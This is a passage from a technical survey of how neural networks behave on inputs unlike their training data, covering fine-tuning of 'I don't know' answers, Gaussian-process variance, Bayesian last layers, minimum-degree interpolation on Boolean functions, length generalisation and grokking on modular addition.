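A second experiment, on trivia questions, compared two ways of assigning the response "I don't know" to fine-tuning examples. When the unfamiliar examples had this response, the model gave it increasingly often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of examples, chosen at random, had it, the model gave it equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. This is strong evidence that the unfamiliar examples set the default answer.

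The effect also appeared when Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more often if abstaining scored −3 and abstained more often if it scored 0. Reward models, which rate other models' answers, defaulted to high or low ratings depending on how the unfamiliar examples in their training data were rated. A reward model that defaults to high ratings can reward invented facts, so they trained reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Language models trained with these reward models wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

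These experiments changed only the treatment of unfamiliar examples, so they show cause and effect for this model. But Llama 2 7B is small by 2026 standards, and it is less certain that much larger models with longer and more varied fine-tuning behave the same way.

### Does the variance give a warning?

The variance of a Gaussian process could show that a prediction is unreliable even when the prediction looks confident. This works with the squared-exponential kernel, at least when inputs have few coordinates, because the variance is low only near training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe this variance as roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training data.

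With the kernels of infinitely wide ReLU networks, the variance before seeing any data already differs between inputs, and similarity under the kernel does not track distance. In one experiment, a Gaussian process with such a kernel, conditioned on 1,000 images of two digits, gave a picture of clothing a much lower variance than one of the ordinary digit images in the test set. Smaller experiments with finite networks gave similar results, so the infinite-width limit probably doesn't cause the problem.

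An extreme case follows directly from the variance formula. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input x by t > 0 multiplies its kernel value with any other input by t. If x is a training input with a noiseless label, the variance at tx is at most

t²k(x,x) − (t k(x,x))² / k(x,x) = 0.

Without biases, one observation removes all uncertainty along the ray, however large t becomes. Scaling up an input in this way also drives a ReLU classifier's confidence toward 100%. With biases, the variance is positive and grows with t, but the prediction grows too, and the confidence depends on which grows faster.

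Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyzed this balance for two-class networks. They leave the trained network unchanged except for its last layer, where they replace the weights with a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained values. If the lead of one class then has mean m and variance v, its probability is approximately the softmax probability for a lead of

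m / √(1 + πv/8).

Far along a ray, m and √v both grow in proportion to t, so the adjusted lead approaches a constant and the confidence stays below 100%. The limit can still be high. When m = 2t, confidence approaches 96% if √v = t and 69% if √v = 4t.

Kristiadi and colleagues measured average confidence on ordinary test images and on noise images scaled up 100 times. For a two-class problem, the ideal confidence on noise is 50%.

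| Two classes from | Test images, ordinary network | Test images, Bayesian last layer | Scaled noise, ordinary network | Scaled noise, Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

The method largely fixed the overconfidence on noise, but it reduced confidence on ordinary images by at least about 20 percentage points. The test somewhat favored the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the width of the weight distribution partly on unscaled noise of the same kind.

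The theorem does not apply to more than two classes, and the results there were mixed. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for a CIFAR-10 network but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for an MNIST network. There was less to gain on unfamiliar images of normal size because ordinary confidence already ranked them well, as one would expect if the network reverts to its default answer. The chance that a CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a house number rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

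*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds infinitely many ReLU features to a trained network so that the variance grows as t³. The mean still grows as t, so the adjusted lead shrinks as 1/√t and the probabilities become equal far away. Predictions near the data hardly change.

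More variance far from the data is not always better. D'Angelo and Henning compared a squared-exponential kernel with a periodic one on data from a periodic function. The periodic kernel had about half the average test error, but its variance stayed low in regions without data. This low variance is correct if the function repeats in those regions, just as the right period made distant points of Rocha and colleagues' radial chirp predictable. Otherwise, the predictions can be wrong even though the variance is low.

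### When averaging makes predictions worse

A Bayesian network averages the predictions of all weight settings that fit the training data, giving more probable settings more influence. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found that this made networks less robust than conventional training to many kinds of image corruption. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one, but on heavily pixelated images it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for conventional training. The study used a computationally intensive sampling method that closely approximates the exact average, so approximation error is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy.

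They trace the problem to weights that the training data don't constrain. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always black (value 0). The weights attached to them have no effect on the training loss, so the Bayesian posterior leaves these weights as random as they were before training. If noise brightens a corner in a test image, the random weights pass that noise on to the rest of the network. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights pushes these weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners.

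Averaging over random weights would cancel their effect in a linear model, but not in a ReLU unit, which discards negative values. If a unit's only input is a pixel of brightness p, with a weight drawn from a standard Gaussian, the unit's average output is about 0.4p even though the average weight is zero. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any linear combination of pixels that is constant in training. A prior that allows little variation in the corresponding weights improved robustness.

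### Why equally good networks disagree

Conventional training without a weight penalty has a similar problem. The gradient for a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weight at its random starting value. This leftover randomness is a simple case of the random part of the kernel formula, which comes from the initial function f₀ and vanishes only on the training inputs.

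The earlier two-parameter model w₁ + w₂x, trained on y = 2 at x = 1, shows how large the disagreement can get. If its parameters start at w₁ and w₂, the trained model is

1 + x + (w₂ − w₁)(x − 1)/2.

The earlier starting values, 0.5 and −0.3, lead to a prediction of 7.4 at x = 10, but −0.4 and 0.6 lead to 15.5. At x = 1.1 the two predictions differ by only 0.09, so tests on inputs close to the training data would barely distinguish these models. Smaller starting values reduce the disagreement in proportion.

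One could train several networks and use their disagreement as a warning that an input is far from the training data. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) showed in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* that such a *deep ensemble* makes more confident predictions than the corresponding Gaussian process. The variance of a random initial network matches only the last layer's contribution to the neural tangent kernel (NTK). He et al. supply the earlier layers' contribution by adding a fixed random function to each network before training. In the limit of infinite width, the ensemble's spread then equals the variance of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel.

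Plenk and colleagues extend the comparison to cross-entropy with a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. In their approximation, the ensemble is again less uncertain than the Gaussian process. Their formula for a new input still starts from f₀(x) and adds a kernel correction, but the correction now leads to finite logits on the training set instead of to the labels. The penalty does not stop the logits of a ReLU network from growing as an input is scaled up. (Their theorem covers only inputs from a bounded region.)

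Networks of finite width disagree because they start with different gradients as well as different functions. According to *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), the initial gradients are random, so each network trains with a slightly different kernel.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found such disagreement in practical systems. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then stress-tested them, for example on altered inputs or particular subgroups. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models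 that performed nearly the same on ordinary test data differed substantially on the stress tests.

The f₀ term explains how this can happen, but it probably doesn't account for all of the differences, because most practical networks leave the kernel regime and a seed can also change the order of the training examples. The variation between models does rule out the simple explanation that the training data push every model toward the same mistake.

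Sometimes the networks in an ensemble fail in the same way, and then the ensemble gives no warning. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks predicted the labels in the training data, so retraining with a different seed would probably produce another network that relies on them. The networks could then all classify a harmless mole with ink around it as cancerous.

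## Logical functions with half the inputs unseen: the lowest-degree answer

Logical functions allow a sharper test than images do, because we can list every function that fits the training data and see which one a network learns. Each input is a list of d bits with values +1 or −1, and some combination of bits never occurs in training. Inputs with that combination are "off distribution" here. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls performance on these inputs *generalization on the unseen*. The paper's networks train on all other inputs until they fit them almost perfectly, so the remaining error comes from how training determines their outputs on the unseen inputs.

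### Functions of bits as sums of products

Any function of bits is a sum of products of bits, each with its own coefficient. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

No bit has to appear twice in a product, because its square is always 1. The *degree* of a function is the number of bits in its largest product, so this function has degree 3. Degree is analogous to frequency for continuous inputs. A product of many bits changes sign whenever any one of them flips, so high-degree functions vary rapidly.

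Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₁ is +1 in every training example. Then x₁x₂ and x₂ fit the training data equally well, and a learner biased toward low degree will learn x₂. On the unseen half of the inputs, where x₁ = −1, the correct label is −x₂. The learner's prediction therefore always has the wrong sign there, and its squared error is 4, whereas predicting 0 would give an error of 1.

### Why low-degree terms cost less

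Abbe and colleagues proved that this happens in *random feature models*, which have one hidden layer with fixed random weights and trained output weights. If the output weights start at zero, training them is kernel regression.

When all inputs are equally likely, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the products of bits. (Training leaves out some inputs, but a function's kernel norm doesn't depend on which input distribution we use to decompose it.) Each hidden unit applies its activation function to a weighted sum of the bits, with weights of typical size 1/√d. If we expand the activation as a power series, the x₂ term is multiplied by one of these weights and the x₁x₂ term by two. The eigenvalue of a product is its average squared coefficient in a hidden unit, which is about 1/d for a single bit and 1/dᵏ for a product of k bits. The product's squared kernel norm is the reciprocal of its eigenvalue,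 or about dᵏ.

In the example, the model can learn any mixture (1 − b)x₂ + bx₁x₂. Up to constant factors, its squared norm is

d(1 − b)² + d²b²,

which is smallest at b = 1/(d + 1).

| Number of bits d | Coefficient of x₂ | Coefficient of x₁x₂ | Squared error on the unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.78 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 3.52 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.92 |

The additional bits have no effect on the label, but they increase the penalty on the high-degree term relative to the low-degree one. A kernel that penalized both terms equally would split the weight equally between them and predict 0 on the unseen half, as such a kernel did earlier for the missing blue circle. The preference for simple functions therefore makes the prediction worse here.

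The theorem covers any target that depends on a fixed number of bits, as long as those bits also define the missing region. As the number of hidden units and then the total number of input bits grow, the model approaches the *minimum-degree interpolator*. This is the function that fits the training data with the least weight on products of the highest degree, then the least on the next highest, and so on. For example, if x₁ is always +1 in training and the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ fit the data with degree 2. Only the second is the minimum-degree interpolator, because it also replaces x₁x₂ with x₂, which has a lower degree. The minimum-degree interpolator is always unique, so the rule gives a definite prediction for every unseen input.

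The lowest-degree answer requires an activation function that contributes products of every relevant degree. ReLU contributes unusually little at odd degrees from 3 upward, the same degrees that were missing from the ReLU network without biases on the circle. This makes a product of three bits about as hard to fit as a product of four. Abbe and colleagues tested this on the target x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆, with x₁ always +1 in training. With ReLU, the random feature model replaced the first product with x₂x₃ but split the second equally between x₁x₄x₅x₆ and x₄x₅x₆. With a polynomial activation, it used the lower-degree product in both cases.

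### Transformers follow the rule on bits

Abbe and colleagues tried three targets on 15 bits, training on every input outside the missing region.

| Target | Missing inputs | Lowest-degree answer |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ |
| Sum of products of three neighboring bits around a ring | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | The same sum, with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 |

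For all three targets, a transformer whose positions can all attend to one another learned functions very close to the lowest-degree answer. For the first target, this answer is −3 on the missing inputs, although the correct label is +1 and no training label was outside the range −1 to 1.

For the third target, the replacement equals 7 on the missing inputs, while x₁x₂x₃ equals −1, so the squared error there should be 64. These inputs make up an eighth of the total, so the average error over all inputs should be 8. The transformer's measured error was 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9 over ten runs.

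*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, predicts the error of a network trained with one bit fixed at +1. In its main task, three bits encode a position in the list, and the label is the majority vote of the bits in a short window that starts there. The prediction uses the bit's *influence*, which for a target with values ±1 is the probability that flipping the bit changes the label. If the network goes on treating the fixed bit as +1, half of its average squared error over all inputs equals that bit's influence. The researchers fixed eight bits in turn, and the errors of a transformer and a fully connected network closely matched the predictions. MLP-Mixer, an architecture without attention, followed the same pattern across bits but had larger errors than predicted.

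The kernel calculation probably isn't the reason trained networks follow the rule. Abbe and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 40 bits instead of 15. The weight on x₁x₂ shrank in the random feature model, as the calculation predicts, but stayed the same in the other networks. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) note in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* that the evidence for the rule in transformers comes from experiments and from proofs about much simpler models.

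One of those simpler models suggests another cause. If x₁ is always +1, its weight and the constant term have the same effect in a linear regression. They receive the same gradient, so each learns half of their combined value. In a linear network with several layers and small initial weights, the constant in the last layer can learn at full speed from the start. The contribution of x₁ passes through several small weights and grows slowly at first, so the constant learns nearly all of the combined value before x₁ contributes much. Abbe and colleagues proved this for two types of linear network.

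### Where the rule weakens

Fully connected networks left some weight on the original high-degree product, which Abbe and colleagues call *leakage*. Raising the learning rate increased leakage, but in their test more than half of the weight always stayed on the lower-degree terms. A two-layer network scaled so that it learns features also showed leakage.

Transformers departed from the rule when each position could attend only to earlier ones and there were no position embeddings, the vectors that tell a transformer where each symbol is. With 16 bits and the target x₁x₂, fixing x₁ left 55% of the weight on x₁x₂, so the output on the unseen half was close to zero. Fixing x₂ instead left almost none. Adding position embeddings reduced the 55% to 17%. A forecast for this kind of transformer therefore has to account for the order of the bits.

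*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives a counterexample. The target is the AND of 20 bits with values 0 and 1, and the last five bits are always 1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores those five bits, so it gives the wrong answer when the only 0 is among them. But a transformer trained on these examples was 100% accurate on such inputs. The paper argues that a transformer can compute AND by searching the whole list for a 0, and that leaving out the last five positions would make this program longer. On this view, transformers tend to learn short programs written in operations that are easy for them, and polynomial degree is only a rough substitute for program length.

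Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every input bit matters to the target. They found something similar with a product of four bits. A transformer almost recovered the product when the input contained no other bits, but gave the lowest-degree answer when they added a few irrelevant bits. That makes their reply plausible, but they did not run this test on AND.

### Inputs with more than two values

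*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) extends the analysis to inputs that aren't bits and shows that the rule often fails there. In its simplest example, the target is the constant 1, x₁ is always 1, and every other input takes at least three values. The lowest-degree answer is the constant 1, but random features with the activation (1 + z)² converge to 0.6 + 0.4x₁ as the number of inputs grows.

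This happens because the input vectors now differ in length. Vectors of +1s and −1s all have the same length, but length varies when each entry can take three or more values, and the squared activation makes the average output of the hidden units vary with it. To produce a constant from this average, the model has to cancel the variation, which becomes inefficient when there are many inputs. The most efficient combination takes 0.2 of the constant from the average output, 0.4 from the biases and 0.4 from x₁.

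Pushkin and colleagues proved that the rule holds again if each symbol is one of several equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, which makes all inputs equally long. It also holds for ordinary numbers if the random weights are very small and the activation is a suitable polynomial.

A transformer departed from the rule too. The target was x₁x₂, with inputs that could be −1, 0 or 1, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1 in training. The lowest-degree answer is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead came close to

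½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4.

| Unseen values of x₁ and x₂ | Target | Lowest-degree answer | Transformer's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

On these inputs, this polynomial equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. Taking a minimum is also a way to compute AND, so in both cases the transformer seems to have learned a function that is simple for a transformer but has a high degree as a polynomial. The learning rate may also matter. At the lower rate used in the experiments with bits, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, though the weight on x₁x₂ was clearly not going to zero.

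### Longer inputs than in training

The same rule explains some failures on longer inputs. The *parity* of a list of ±1 bits is their product, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Since a +1 leaves the product unchanged, we can treat the number of −1s as the length of the problem. Abbe and colleagues proved that if training includes only inputs with at most r bits equal to −1, exactly one function of degree r or less fits the data.

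| Number of −1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lowest-degree answer, training up to one | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
| Lowest-degree answer, training up to two | 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 | 17 |

When the training inputs contain at most one −1, the lowest-degree answer continues in a straight line beyond them, much as ReLU networks do beyond the range of their data. When the training inputs contain slightly more −1s, the answer follows a parabola, which is even farther off at four −1s. Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the parity of 15 bits and found that it put more weight on low-degree products and less on the full product when the training inputs had fewer −1s, as the rule predicts.

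In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, small transformers did no better than chance on parity and addition when the input sequences were at least five symbols longer than those in training. But they counted almost perfectly on sequences up to twice the training length. According to the paper, the results differ because counting has a short program that works at every length.

The design of the network also affects what counts as simple. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, analyzed a simplified attention layer whose weights depend only on position. If the position embeddings are absolute, training gives zero weight to interactions between two positions beyond the training length. If they are relative, one weight applies to every pair of positions the same distance apart, so short examples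 also set the weights for longer inputs. This works when the target needs no distance greater than those in training.

Chen and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can extend every possible target to longer inputs. Guarantees are possible if the target belongs to a restricted class. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), two transformers with fixed numerical precision that agree on all strings up to a certain length also agree on all longer ones. Training would have to cover strings up to that length. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) conclude from their bounds that more complex tasks require richer training data.

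### Making another answer cheapest

A few examples from the missing region can rule out the lowest-degree answer. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work in which a tiny share of long examples greatly improved accuracy on long inputs. A model trained only on three-digit additions can fit them while ignoring any later digits, but it can't fit even a few five-digit examples that way.

The effect of adding examples depends on which ones are added. If the target is x₁x₂ and training includes only inputs with x₁ = +1, the lowest-degree answer is x₂. Adding inputs with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1 rules out x₂, and the lowest-degree answer becomes x₁ + x₂ − 1. This function is correct on the added inputs, but where both bits are −1, the prediction changes from −1 to −3, farther from the correct value of 1. The lowest-degree answer becomes x₁x₂ only when training also includes examples with both bits equal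 to −1, which completes the four combinations.

The order of training examples can also help. Abbe and colleagues trained a network first on inputs with few −1s, then gradually added inputs with more, so that the low-degree answer at each stage contained products the network could build on in the next. With this *curriculum*, a fully connected network learned the parity of 30 bits, which it had failed to learn without the curriculum even from 100,000 examples. The final stage used examples from the whole input space, so the curriculum made learning easier but did not replace missing data.

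The model can also write out intermediate steps, which turns one high-degree problem into many simple ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, transformers that kept a running record of the parity generalized perfectly to inputs of length 50 once training included lengths up to 40.

The designer can also directly change which solutions training favors. For the target on a ring of bits, Abbe and colleagues added a penalty on outputs that change when the bits are rearranged, and the transformer's error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) changed the attention pattern instead. When trained on x₁x₂ without the case where both bits are −1, standard transformers were right on every seen input and wrong on every unseen one in all five runs. Adding an adjustable attention mask that favored interaction between the two relevant bits raised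 accuracy on unseen inputs to 100%. Random masks of the same size did not help, so the improvement came from the mask's structure. To design it, Ma and colleagues had to know in advance which bits interact.

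## Modular addition: where a fixed kernel fails and ability arrives late

On some problems, a network learns how its inputs interact only long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers call this delay *grokking*. The standard example is addition modulo a prime p, which works like a clock with p hours. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2.

The unfamiliar inputs here are pairs of numbers missing from the training set, though both numbers appear in other training pairs. Experimenters also choose the missing pairs at random, which makes this test milder than most of the others, but common fixed kernels still fail it.

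### Perfect on the training pairs, then a long wait

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of modular arithmetic and similar operations. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. For division modulo 97, with half of all pairs in the training set, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other pairs hardly changed for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to reach a similar level. The loss on those pairs rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, which would normally be a good reason to stop training.

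The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, the network needed roughly a quarter of the table to generalize. Near that point, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes to training. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

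### Why a fixed kernel cannot fill in the table

The kernel of a wide, fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two input vectors and the angle between them. When each number is encoded as its own symbol, the vectors for all pairs of numbers have the same length, so the kernel value depends only on whether two pairs share both numbers, one number or none.

This measure of similarity is misleading for addition. Each answer occurs exactly once in every row and column of the addition table, so two different pairs with the same answer never share a number in the same position.

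For p = 3 there are nine sums. The kernel compares two sums by squaring the number of positions where their operands match, which gives 4, 1 or 0. When kernel regression is trained on every sum except 1 + 2, with a target score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, it ranks the right answer to 1 + 2 last, giving 0 a score of −0.15 and 1 and 2 a score of 0.38 each.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a general result about squared error for every kernel that stays the same when the numbers are renamed. For such a kernel, the addition table is exactly as hard to learn as a version with its rows, columns and answers scrambled. With n examples, kernel regression can only return weighted sums of n kernel copies, and sums of the same n copies can't come close to most of the scrambled tables.

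The same conclusion follows from the kernel's eigenfunctions. Apart from a constant, addition is made up of eigenfunctions that depend on both numbers together. There are (p − 1)² of these, all with the same eigenvalue, so the kernel does not favor the ones that addition uses. With n examples, the fractions learned of each eigenfunction add up to at most n, so at most n/(p − 1)² of each of these is learned. The error over the whole table therefore falls about as fast as it would if the learner memorized the training pairs and guessed the rest.

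The proof covers two forms of the task.

| Task | Possible examples | Fixed kernel with this symmetry | Network that learns features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer to a + b | p² | a constant fraction of p² | about p^(5/3) |
| Judge whether a + b = c | p³ | a constant fraction of p³ | about p² |

Below that constant fraction, the kernel's expected squared error is at least half that of always predicting zero. The last column leaves out logarithmic factors and applies to two-layer networks that fit the training data while keeping their largest weight small. For the first task, they must also fit the data with a wide margin relative to that weight. In experiments, gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight found such networks. The constants are unknown, so the formulas show only how the number of examples needed grows with p. If p rises from 97 to 997, the addition table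 becomes 106 times larger, but the network needs only about 49 times as many examples.

A classifier can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for classification accuracy.

The symmetry alone doesn't cause the fixed kernel's failure, because gradient descent on the actual network also performs equally well under every renaming of the numbers, yet it generalizes. It can generalize because the labels change the network's similarity measure during training.

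### From the kernel regime to feature learning

This suggests that the delay occurs because the network first fits the training pairs in the kernel regime, where it can't generalize, and learns useful features later. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the empirical NTK of their two-layer networks changed little until the networks had fitted the training pairs, then changed drastically. Smaller initial weights, which force a network out of the kernel regime before it can fit the data, shortened or removed the delay but slowed training.

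Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues had already proposed this explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) and tested it on a mathematically simpler problem, learning the square of one linear combination of D input coordinates. The initial NTK gives linear functions an eigenvalue of 1/D and quadratic functions an eigenvalue of order 1/D², so kernel regression needs about D² examples (and about Dᵏ for a polynomial of degree k). Networks that learn features need only about D.

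The network should grok between these two numbers, and it did. It first partly fitted the data with a linear function, which is useless for this target, and the test loss rose. Later its weights lined up with the right combination of coordinates, and the test loss fell.

On this account, grokking requires an initial kernel poorly suited to the target, enough data for feature learning but not for the kernel, and training that starts in the kernel regime. To test the first condition, Kumar and colleagues used eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix as labels. The network generalized immediately on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

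To test the last condition, they multiplied the network's output by a constant α. With a large α, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, so training stays closer to the kernel regime. Increasing α lengthened the delay and reducing it removed it, on the polynomial task, on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer. Some networks grokked without weight decay while their weights grew, which rules out shrinking weights as a general explanation.

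The transformer evidence is weaker than it looks. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) points out that Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² when they changed α. This keeps the early steps comparable under squared error and plain gradient descent. But the transformers were trained on cross-entropy with AdamW, which already rescales its steps, so the division also changed the effective learning rate and weight decay. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, a larger α led to earlier generalization, the opposite of the original trend.

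They also found that the transformer's features changed continuously throughout training. The position of layer normalization strongly affected the delay, which was shortest with normalization only on the inputs to the fully connected block.

Singh and colleagues studied only transformers that learn modular addition with adaptive optimizers, so the polynomial result stands. For transformers, the move from the kernel regime to feature learning is probably only part of the explanation. But Mohamadi and colleagues reported that simple transformers leave the kernel regime only after fitting the training data. One group tracked the NTK and the other tracked the features just before the output, which may explain some of the disagreement.

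### Kernels that change during training

Grokking doesn't require a neural network. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced it with kernel regression and no gradient descent. Their method, the *recursive feature machine*, repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly with kernel regression.
2. Measure which changes to the input affect the fitted function most, on average over the training examples.
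3. Stretch the inputs along those directions, which changes the kernel, and fit again.

On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then quickly rose to 100%. The training loss was zero after every round, so it did not predict the rise. The test loss also stayed flat and then dropped, even when measured only on the output for the correct answer.

The matrix that stretches the inputs changed gradually throughout training. It approached a *circulant* form, in which the entry linking two numbers depends only on their difference modulo p (or, in a variant, their sum). Its closeness to circulant form and its similarity to the matrix at the end of training both increased steadily while accuracy was still near zero. Someone who knew neither the solution nor the finished model could not have used these measures to predict that accuracy would rise.

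Mallinar and colleagues then transformed the inputs with a random matrix of this form and gave them to an ordinary fixed kernel, which generalized better than the machine that had to learn its own features. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues, because the transformed kernel no longer stays the same under every renaming. A fixed kernel can learn modular addition if someone builds the cyclic order of the numbers into it. The transformation also helped neural networks. Trained on 17.5% of the pairs, they reached 100% accuracy within several hundred epochs with the transformation, but failed to reach it within 3,000 epochs without it.

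Modular addition also allows inputs that are truly off distribution. The first number could be a blend of half "2" and half "4", which no training set contains, so the ordinary pairs don't determine the answer.

Mallinar and colleagues proved that kernel regression trained on the whole table, with suitable circulant matrices, carries out an algorithm previously found in trained networks. When this algorithm adds 1 to the blend, it gives 3 and 5 a score of one half each. Two very different learners may therefore agree on inputs unlike any in training. The proof uses hand-picked matrices, a separate one for each answer, so it doesn't establish that the trained models agree.

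Late generalization doesn't prove feature learning either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in Gaussian process regression and even in linear regression, where the features can't change. The formula for learning speeds allows for this. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 along some direction but, by chance, only 0.01 in the training sample, and the model starts with a coefficient error of 1 there. This error initially adds only 0.01 to the training loss but 1 to the test loss. Because the eigenvalue for that direction is also 0.01, the contribution to the test loss doesn't fall below 0.01 until time 230 (step size × steps).

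### Transfer between tasks, and harder images

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader case against fixed kernels. Since hidden units barely change in the kernel regime, a unit that detects cars after training would have to detect them before training too. The post concludes that pretraining on one task can't help with another in this regime, although practitioners constantly rely on pretraining for this purpose.

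A commenter replied that many tiny changes can add up, as St-Arnaud and colleagues later argued. The commenter added that training on an old task at least gives the new task a different starting point. The post's author accepted that some combinations of units change and narrowed the claim. Since the kernel stays the same, only the starting function carries over, and it helps only if the old and new targets have similar values.

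The two-parameter model w₁ + w₂x shows how weak this kind of transfer is. Suppose the model has learned the function 2x from an old task, and the new task supplies one observation at x = 1. If the new target is also 2x, the model is right everywhere. If the new target is −2x, training turns the model into the constant −2, which is wrong by 18 at x = 10. A model that started from zero would be wrong by only 9. Yet the old task contained the useful information that the output is proportional to x. A learner that had kept this as a feature would need only one observation to learn either target.

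Another commenter asked why the kernel limit couldn't amount to a preference for simple functions. The author replied that there is a proof that functions with a high probability under random weights are simple, but no proof that every simple function has a high probability. Modular addition supports this caution, since its rule is very short but a symmetric kernel gives it no more weight than a scrambled table.

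The best evidence in the discussion is a comparison the author cites between trained networks and kernel regression with the same networks' empirical NTK. Kernel regression was less accurate by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Much wider networks narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The first commenter found this moderately convincing. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but if harder tasks depend more on learned features, we would expect the gap to grow with the difficulty of the images, as it did.

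### Learning curves that fall in steps

A fixed kernel can improve suddenly as the amount of training data increases, so a sudden gain from more data need not come from feature learning.

*Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) treats the sphere as a natural test case because standardized data with many coordinates often lie close to one. If a kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, its eigenfunctions on a sphere in d dimensions are polynomials, and those of the same degree share an eigenvalue. There are d of degree 1, about d²/2 of degree 2 and about d³/6 of degree 3. The kernel therefore learns polynomials of the same degree together, from about d examples for degree 1 and about d² for degree 2.

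The table uses the earlier formula for shares with d = 100, no ridge, and a kernel that gives equal total weight to each degree from 0 to 3.

| Examples | Share of degree 1 learned | Share of degree 2 learned | Share of degree 3 learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 59% | 4% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 98% | 55% |

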